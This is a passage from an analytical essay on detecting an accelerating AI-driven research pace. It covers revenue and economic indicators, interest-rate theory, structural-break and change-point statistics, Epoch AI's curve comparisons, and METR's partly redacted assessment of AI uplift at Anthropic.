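These figures could show accelerating growth even if no company sped up, because the faster-growing companies make up a larger share of the total each year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it could no longer take customers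 from OpenAI.

In an October essay, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, but then stalled. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that it was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's target.

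Annualised revenue is partly a projection. OpenAI adds its subscription income to an estimate of a year's income from usage, based on recent months. Companies also count revenue differently. Many outlets reported $70 billion for OpenAI in September, but Axios explained in October that this figure included the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic's figures do.

OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Customers may have moved to Anthropic, and research can speed up inside a company even when its latest product disappoints buyers. A revenue boom is also only weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, since a model can be very useful to customers without being much use in AI research. Chip supply also limits revenue. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, but Todd doubted that this could continue because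 there was too little computing power to serve the demand.

Rising prices for computing power may be a sign that AI workers are becoming as useful as office staff, because companies would then bid up the price of the chips that run them. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that renting an H100 chip cost about $2 an hour and that one chip could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, while a typical American office worker earned about $50 an hour. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year but had just risen by 30 per cent in four months. A chip shortage or one popular product could also cause such a rise, so a few months of higher prices are only weak evidence that AI workers have become more useful.

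Spending on chips mainly reflects what companies expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer future economic growth from investment and industry forecasts. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030, a range too wide to distinguish a moderate boom from an explosion. The companies could also be wrong, and extra chips can speed up AI progress even if people do all the research.

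A shift from salaries to computing within a research budget could mean that AI agents are replacing staff, but it could also come from higher chip prices or from larger experiments designed by people. If a company spends $100 million each on salaries and computing, and computing becomes 30 per cent more expensive, computing's share rises from 50 to 57 per cent even though the company buys no more of it. Spending on AI agents that do research, measured separately from training and customer use, would be better evidence of automation.

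### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests of whether computing was about to push economic growth above 20 per cent a year. The main question is whether computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. If they can do so easily, growth accelerates because the economy uses more and more of the input that improves fastest. Otherwise, scarce labour and materials hold growth back however good computers become.

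In one of Nordhaus's simulations, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and substitutes fairly easily for a fixed supply of labour. Growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years, and it passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of national income passes 80 per cent. That share is therefore a simple test of how close an economy is to explosive growth. In the United States it was around 40 per cent in 2015 and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80 per cent after about 85 years, around 2100, give or take 20 years.

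A second test uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. Productivity growth should speed up as an explosion approaches, but it was only 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014, well below its peak in the 1950s. A third test is whether computers, software and similar assets make up a growing share of all capital. Their share was growing, but so slowly that Nordhaus put the threshold more than a century away.

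Nordhaus published the study in a journal in 2021, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates these three tests every month alongside nine other indicators. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gives the results as of 1 July.

| Test | Latest observation | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Still on its long upward trend | Strong |
| Computing equipment as a share of all equipment | Back to its level of the early 2000s | Mild |
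| Total factor productivity growth | No break from recent levels | None |

The lab rates two of the 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees no decisive sign of a transformation. It judges each indicator against simulations based on data up to 2019. A value above 80 per cent of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence, and a value above 95 per cent counts as strong. Even if nothing had changed, about two or three of the 12 indicators would score mild or strong by chance.

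Six is more than that, but several indicators overlap. The simulations also hold each series near its 2010 level, so an old trend that continues can score as strong evidence. The lab does this deliberately, because a persistent trend could itself be part of a transformation. But capital's share was rising long before generative AI, so its strong rating is not evidence that AI has changed anything.

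The lab dropped another of Nordhaus's tests, which tracks the ratio of capital to output, because economists disagree about whether a rise or a fall would be the warning sign. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise before an explosion. The lab thinks it might rise at first but would eventually fall, as each machine produced more.

US productivity growth may be starting to rise. Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks companies are beginning to benefit from earlier investment in AI, but wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. But the lab's July reading shows no break in labour productivity.

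Official statistics also miss some benefits, such as the value people get from free AI tools. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up 54 per cent in a year. The increase of about $60 billion equals roughly 0.2 per cent of US GDP, far too little for official statistics to be missing an explosion in output.

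### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets could react before output does, because investors trade on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now. Lenders then have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In a standard economic model,

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth of the economy. ρ is how much people prefer to have money now, and σ is how strongly they want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. A high risk of human extinction would also raise rates, since people who doubt they will survive have little reason to save.

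The US 30-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either explosive growth was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), gives evidence for the theory that higher growth expectations raise long-term real rates. They consider share prices less useful, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them.

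One objection is that uncertainty makes people save more, which holds interest rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected growth reaches about 7 per cent a year, but the risk is so great that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

Inequality could even push interest rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. If most of the gains go to people who own shares, the people who hold safe bonds may not expect to become richer. Chow and colleagues had already replied to a simpler version of this objection. They argued that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth above 30 per cent could not happen without benefits across the economy. The first argument is weaker if the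 newly rich hold few safe bonds, and the second doesn't cover growth of 11 per cent.

Market data also contradict the simple prediction that long-term interest rates rise when investors expect transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors may have lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. They may also have expected AI to increase savings by the wealthy or to make government debt safer. The data can't separate these explanations.

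Between its June and July readings, the Stanford lab upgraded real interest rates from neutral to mild evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion. If good news about AI can lower rates, the July reading is only weak support for an approaching explosion, and low rates are equally weak evidence against one.

### Why output could move last

An explosion driven by software could begin inside a few companies before anyone else uses the new models. Even after the models are released, AI would at first be too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. If AI services make up 0.5 per cent of GDP, for example, doubling in a year would add half a percentage point to growth, and tripling would add one point. That difference is within the normal yearly variation in GDP growth, and it would be smaller still if customers paid for AI by cutting other spending.

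Growth then depends on how much of the rest of the economy AI can do. Better software can design a drug in minutes, but trials, factories and construction still take time. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough for explosive growth. The figure is this low because they assume that the tasks left to people never become bottlenecks. In one of their rough calculations, which also ignores bottlenecks, fully automating software research and a small part of everything else leads to unlimited growth within six years. But if the feedback is only just strong enough, many decades could pass before output takes off, and growth statistics could look ordinary long after the economy had passed the threshold for explosive growth.

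## Detecting acceleration in short, noisy series

Whichever indicator people watch, they have to decide from scattered points whether the slope has changed. Statisticians have good tests for this, but they designed most of them for long, regular records such as quarterly GDP. The record of AI models is short and uneven. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses just 15 models from METR's time-horizon data, each among the best when it came out. The first four span four years, while the last ten appeared within about 18 months. Nobody knows in advance when the slope will change, and the newest readings, which matter most for a warning, have no later readings to confirm them.

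### Testing for a break

The Chow test suits a date that someone has fixed in advance, such as the release of the first reasoning model. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole series, on a scale where steady exponential growth is straight, and adds up the squared errors. The next step is to fit separate lines before and after the date and add up their squared errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would usually produce. The test statistic is

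F = [(E₁ − E₂) / k] ÷ [E₂ / (n − m)]

E₁ and E₂ are the squared errors from fitting one line and two lines, k is the number of parameters the second line adds, n is the number of observations and m is the number of parameters in both lines together. Suppose 20 models give E₁ = 10 and E₂ = 6. The second line adds a level and a slope, so k = 2 and m = 4, and F is (4 ÷ 2) ÷ (6 ÷ 16), or 5.3. In a large sample with no break, F exceeds 3.0 only 5 per cent of the time, so 5.3 would count as a break.

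If the date is unknown, the analyst can run the Chow test at every plausible date and keep the largest F. This procedure, called the sup-F test, needs a higher threshold because the largest of many chance results is bigger than a typical one. The tables in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) imply that searching the middle 70 per cent of a series raises the threshold from 3.0 to 5.9 in this example, so the same F of 5.3 is no longer significant. When only one parameter can change, such as the slope, the threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three. These values assume that the explanatory variables have no trend, so they are only a guide when the variable is the calendar date.

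Standard tests for a break also assume a large sample. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives a cautionary example from about 200 quarters of US GDP. The sup test on a forecasting equation seems to find a break, because a result that strong would supposedly occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But when Hansen simulated many series with no break and ran the same search on each, about 11 per cent produced a result at least as strong, so the evidence for a break largely disappeared.

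Jaffe and Sherburn applied the same kind of check to their much shorter series on research taste. They ran a Chow test at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series with no break. For models' compute multipliers, the largest F statistic was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand of the artificial series produced an F statistic that large.

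For the models' final scores, the largest F was 7.2, on the same date. This would look like a clear break if the date had been chosen in advance, since the threshold for a series this short is just under 4. It also exceeds the large-sample threshold for a search over dates. But 12 per cent of the artificial series had a peak at least that high. Someone who picked the date from the chart and then ran an ordinary Chow test would have announced an acceleration on weak evidence.

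### Dating the break

The date with the largest F is also the best estimate of when the break happened, though often a poor one. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data, the estimated break fell on GPT-5.2's release in only 48 per cent of the resamples. Allowing for uncertainty about the date widened the interval for the new doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online post, looks for a break in the time horizon trend using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A line with one bend scored better than a straight line. When the author repeatedly dropped a fifth of the AI models and estimated the date of the bend again, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from January 2023 to May 2024. Most fell in early 2024, before the first reasoning model came out in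 September 2024, so the author doubted that reasoning models fully explained the change, but the date is too uncertain to settle the question.

Different measures can also give different dates and sizes for an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024 on the ECI, but by 40 per cent in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Both estimates allow for only one change in trend.

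A series may have more than one break in trend, and an intelligence explosion that began in 2026 would come after the 2024 speed-up. The Bai–Perron method finds the set of break dates that leaves the smallest total squared error, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. A simpler version finds one break, splits the series there and tests each part again. After a split in 2024, however, any later break must be detected from the few models released since then.

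The usual search also leaves out the last 15 per cent of the series, because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. In three years of monthly readings, that is the most recent five months. Hansen describes a test by Andrews that covers this gap. It measures how far the last few readings depart from the trend and compares that departure with the departure in every earlier run of the same length. With 20 earlier readings and runs of three, there are only 18 runs to compare, so a result below 5 per cent requires the newest three readings to depart further from the trend than every earlier run.

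### How long a change takes to show

Suppose the doubling time of some capability measure falls from seven months to four. The slope rises from 0.143 to 0.250 doublings a month, a change of 0.107. Assume one reading a month and noise with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so that a typical reading is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4. If the old slope is known, the standard error of the new slope after n months is

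0.5 · √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

| Months since the change | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the new slope | 0.120 | 0.077 | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| Change of 0.107, in standard errors | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Growth in capability since the change | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 5.7-fold | 8-fold | 11-fold |

The change reaches about two standard errors after ten months. The chance of detecting it is then only about 50%, because noise will push the estimated slope below the threshold about half the time. If the analyst also has to search for the date of the change, the threshold rises to roughly three standard errors, which takes 13 or 14 months to reach. After 12 months, capability has doubled three times, whereas under the old trend it would have doubled less than twice.

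Halving the noise, or taking four readings a month instead of one, shortens the wait only from ten months to between six and seven. Uncertainty about the old slope matters little if the earlier record is good. With two years of earlier monthly readings, it lowers the result after 12 months only from 2.6 to 2.4 standard errors.

Much of the delay comes from having to tell a faster trend from a one-off jump. The formula lets the new line start at any level, so a jump alone would not look like a steeper slope. If the analyst could rule out a jump and knew when the change began, six months would be enough to reach two standard errors. But new kinds of model produce jumps, so the analyst often could not justify ruling them out.

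*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a much shorter detection delay. The paper simulates dozens of models a year, suddenly doubles the rate of progress, and fits a line with one bend to the best models' scores. This usually detected the acceleration within two or three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise affected the delay most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

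This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. The method raised an alarm whenever the new slope was steep enough compared with the old one, without requiring the difference to be statistically significant. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. If an acceleration has a 10 per cent chance of being under way, and the method never misses one, an alarm raises that chance to only about 23 per cent. The paper recommends using the method to choose what to investigate further.

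On the real data, the same method estimated that progress sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024. That was just short of the twofold change the researchers were looking for, so one of the clearest accelerations in the data would not have triggered a warning.

### Monitoring as the data arrive

The tests above apply to a finished record. Running one every month raises the risk of a false alarm, because each run can produce one. Twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false alarm 46 per cent of the time. Monthly tests overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

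CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method for continuous monitoring. Each month, the analyst measures how far the new reading lies above the old trend, in units of the usual noise, and adds it to a running total after subtracting a small allowance:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − a)

Here zₙ is the month's deviation and a is the allowance, often 0.5. The total returns to zero when readings are ordinary and climbs when they stay high. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit, often 5. In the example above, the new trend diverges from the old one by 0.21 noise units a month. Without noise, the total would stay at zero for two months and pass 5 in the ninth. If the old trend were known exactly and the errors were independent, false alarms would occur about once in 900 readings.

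The old slope is an estimate, and with two years of monthly readings its standard error is about 0.015 doublings a month. If the true slope is higher than the estimate by that amount, the small monthly gaps add up and can set off the alarm in about three years, even if the rate of progress hasn't changed. A single jump of one doubling would also set off CUSUM, in the fourth month. An alarm therefore means that the readings have departed from the estimated trend, and it takes more readings to tell whether progress is accelerating.

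Monitors also have to decide which period defines the old trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI companies' definitions of dangerous acceleration, argues for a fixed baseline. If the baseline keeps moving forward, it comes to include the acceleration it is supposed to reveal. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 50 per cent every year. A company that compares each year with the one before will never see the pace double, although after four years progress is about five times as fast as at the start.

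Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability of a break instead of an alarm. The analyst first assigns a probability to there being no break and to a break at each possible date. The analyst then calculates how well each possibility predicts the data, averaging over plausible slopes, and updates the probabilities. A reader commenting on the METR post suggested starting with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an unbroken line.

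Those odds give a break a 20 per cent chance, or 1 per cent for each of 20 possible dates. Suppose a break at one date explains the data 200 times as well as an unbroken line does, while a break at any other date explains them no better than the line. The probability of a break then rises to about 73 per cent. The calculation allows for having searched 20 dates, any of which could have fitted well by luck. The result can be updated with every new model, but it depends on the starting probabilities, and people who disagree about those may still disagree after a few months of data.

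### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Progress could speed up gradually as well as through a break, so in April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | It stays constant |
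| Reasoning split | Reasoning and other models each have their own constant pace |
| Piecewise line | It changes once, if the data justify a bend |
| Log-augmented line | It rises slowly, with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | It rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

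All four measures use scales on which steady exponential growth in capability appears as a roughly straight line. An "exponential" curve for the logarithm of the time horizon therefore means the horizon itself grows faster than exponentially.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the time horizon, it used expanding-window validation. It first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the time horizons of later models, then repeated both steps after adding each new observation. The main score was the average size of the errors over the six months after each cutoff.

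Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster. It repeated the comparison with single observations or blocks of data left out to check how secure each winning curve was. It counted another curve among the best if that curve beat the winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

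Splitting reasoning models from other models did best across the three measures that showed acceleration. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. However, a forecaster at the start of 2024 would not have known to treat reasoning models separately.

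WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single trend line predicted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore good in those fields and much weaker elsewhere.

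Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate because several accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well as separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models did. Some of these curves imply very different futures, but they differ little over the six-month period that Epoch AI mainly used to judge them.

### Exponential, hyperbolic or levelling off

Compare two paths that both start with a doubling time of seven months. One keeps that doubling time. The other is hyperbolic and would reach infinity after 60 months, following

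x = (1 − t/60)^(−5.94)

| Months | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings, exponential | 0.86 | 1.71 | 3.43 | 5.14 | 6.86 |
| Doublings, hyperbolic | 0.90 | 1.91 | 4.38 | 7.85 | 13.8 |

After six months, the exponential and hyperbolic paths differ by less than a tenth of the noise in a single reading. By month 24 the gap is nearly one doubling, but an analyst doesn't know the true starting slope and would fit a steeper exponential. One with a doubling time of 5.5 months stays within about 0.2 doublings of the hyperbolic path for the whole two years. With monthly readings and the same noise, the curvature over those two years is less than one standard error. After three years it is about three standard errors, but by then the hyperbola is only two years from becoming infinite.

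No real process becomes infinite, so the practical way to tell hyperbolic growth from a single break in the trend is to check whether doubling times keep shrinking. On this hyperbolic path, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before, whereas a single break shortens the doubling time only once. The doubling time reported for METR's time horizon rose from about 2.9 months in January 2026 to 3.6 in November, so it did not keep shrinking. But METR changed its tasks in between, and the uneven link that Nguyen and Fithian found between task length and difficulty can bend the curve by itself.

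The same difficulty applies to detecting a slowdown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve closely resembles an exponential, so data that have not begun to level off are almost useless for predicting when they will. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data and placed its turning point in June 2025, after which growth would slow. Their curve had a smaller squared error than METR's exponential. But they measured the error on the horizons themselves, which gives most of the weight to the few longest ones, whereas METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues noted that the two fits were not directly comparable.

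Later measurements are evidence against that curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at the turning point. The longest horizon METR had measured by June 2025 was about two hours, which implies a ceiling of around four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval was above five hours.

Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show how fragile such extrapolations are, not as a forecast. Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, basic language models and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The two turning points fall in November 2024 and June 2026. When one technology takes off as another levels off, their product can look exponential for years. On this view, the line on the logarithmic chart stays straight only as long as someone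 keeps inventing the next technology in time, and no one can tell from the chart in advance whether the next one will be late.

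## Working out how much of a speed-up AI caused

After researchers find that a trend has steepened, they still have to explain why. One method is growth accounting, which economists use to calculate total factor productivity. Researchers list the other inputs that could have raised the pace, estimate how much each one added, and subtract those amounts from the total. The remainder includes AI's contribution and the effect of anything missing from the list.

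For AI progress, the list starts with larger training runs and better software. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from software. The overall pace, compared with the old one, is then

m = s · f + (1 − s) · c

Here f and c are the current growth rates of software efficiency and training computation, each measured on a logarithmic scale as a multiple of its normal rate. In Anthropic's example, both normally triple in a year, so s is 0.5. Larger training runs alone would double the overall pace if c were 3, which would require training computation to grow 27-fold every year.

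Only a change in an input's growth rate can explain a change in the pace of progress. If a company has always expanded its research staff by half each year, the existing trend already includes the benefit. If it starts doubling its staff each year instead, after one year it has a third more researchers than it would have had at the old rate. If labour and computing power for experiments each make up half of research input, software then improves about 15 per cent faster, and overall progress is only about 8 per cent faster.

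Extra computing power for experiments could explain more of the speed-up. If the same company had four times as much of it as the old trend implied, it would improve its software twice as fast, and its overall pace would rise by half.

New data and new training methods are harder to account for, because they have no natural unit of measurement and their benefits can arrive in bursts. They also overlap with automation. If an AI model writes the practice tasks its successor trains on, an analyst could credit the gain to data or to AI.

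### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to separate these causes using data from inside a company. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

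On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published measurement is the AECI. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025.

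The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Other choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison understate its progress.

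Developers are also hard to compare because of how Anthropic builds the index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and few results connect them to Epoch AI's public data.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. This roughly matches METR's measurement of 1.9 times the old pace, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

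Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though its public wording was more cautious. In its public risk report that August, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

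*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the team doesn't seem to have been looking for this result.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

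Readers can see the AECI scores bend upward, but they can't do the subtraction that growth accounting requires. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, along with a wide range of other evidence that progress has sped up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress later.

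An Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favours an explanation for the speed-up that is redacted, and METR could describe it only as a non-AI factor. Readers can't tell what it is, how much it might explain or how METR weighed it. dprkay also counts two of the 11 quoted researchers as mentioning hiring, which one considered the biggest factor and the other ranked in the top two.

The 80 per cent figure is therefore best treated as the testimony of informed outsiders. It deserves more weight than a guess from public data, because METR saw internal figures on each kind of training. But publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

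### How productive researchers would have to be

Another way to test the attribution is to ask what it implies about people's work. If AI is responsible for a doubling of the overall pace, and training computation grows as before, then m is 2 and c is 1. The equation above gives

f = 1 + 1/s

Software must improve 3 times as fast if it accounted for half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it accounted for two-thirds. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

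The software speed-up, f, can be used to estimate how much more productive researchers became. Suppose again that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that computing power stays on its old trend. Making researchers U times as productive then speeds up software progress by the square root of U, so U is the square of f. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for f implies that researchers became 4 to 9 times as productive.

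Squaring magnifies any uncertainty about the pace. The table assumes that half of earlier progress came from software and that AI caused all of the speed-up in each row.

| Overall pace | Where the figure comes from | Pace of software progress | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's analysis choices | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | All developers included | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | The part METR credits to AI | 2.4 | 5.8 |
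| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's analysis choices | 4.8 | 23 |

The weight on labour matters as much. If software supplied half of earlier progress, doubling the overall pace of progress requires multiplying labour by about 5 when labour's weight is 0.7, and by about 39 when it is 0.3. Both weights are within the range Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible.

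These figures apply to the start of the speed-up. Cotra settles on an uplift of about 10 today because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. Before AI contributed much, companies offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas by hiring more people and buying more chips. If those inputs keep growing only at their old rates, AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace.

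In Cotra's low case, software improves twice as fast as before and the uplift starts at 4. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year, and each doubling of efficiency halves the progress a given input produces. After six months at the new pace, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would have been at the old one, so researchers need 1.7 times as much input to maintain the new pace. Since computing power is still on its old trend, that takes three times as much labour, which raises the necessary uplift from 4 to 12.

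If software improves three times as fast, the necessary uplift rises from 9 to 81 over the same six months. Nobody has reported an uplift near 81. Under the example's other assumptions, either software is not improving three times as fast, it has not been doing so for long, or ideas are running out more slowly than assumed. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

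Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models give them an uplift of a factor of about 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation could have produced almost any number from 3 to 30. The staff may also have reported speed instead of value, and in METR's survey of technical workers the median gain in speed was roughly 1.5 to 2 times the gain in value. If Anthropic's staff overstate by the same proportion, their uplift is between 6 and 8, which would still be enough for a large speed-up.

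Anthropic's code output suggests a smaller uplift. Kwa's formula turned an eightfold rise in code into an uplift of 2.8. For coding alone to produce an uplift of 10, output would have to be 100 times its old level. With output at eight times its old level, an uplift of 10 would require AI to make the other half of a researcher's job about 12 times as productive. The eightfold figure is for the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has had stronger models since then, so the two estimates may differ partly because they are for different dates. But for both to be right, uplift would have had to rise very quickly over the summer.

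Cotra's calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments has not grown faster than before. METR's public statement rules out faster growth only in training computation, which is a different input. Tadepalli objects that additional computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's speed-up. If Anthropic had four times as much of it as its old trend implied, tripling the pace of software progress would take an uplift of 2.25 instead of 9. Computing power and AI assistance would then have contributed similar amounts.

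### A late switch to reinforcement learning

Anthropic may simply have adopted a known training method later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models and coincided with the first reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, and the change shows even in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models.

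OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends each followed a fairly straight line before and after a break, at which the slope roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the industry as a whole did not double its pace twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's later break should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, which was large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

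The timing supports this argument. In the last quarter of 2025, just after the break, Anthropic's engineers merged about 2.5 times as much code as in earlier years. That would make progress only 1.14 times as fast, using the same conversions that gave 1.4 times for eight times as much code. Improvements also take time to reach a finished model, so AI assistance probably explains little of the speed-up in the first few months after the break.

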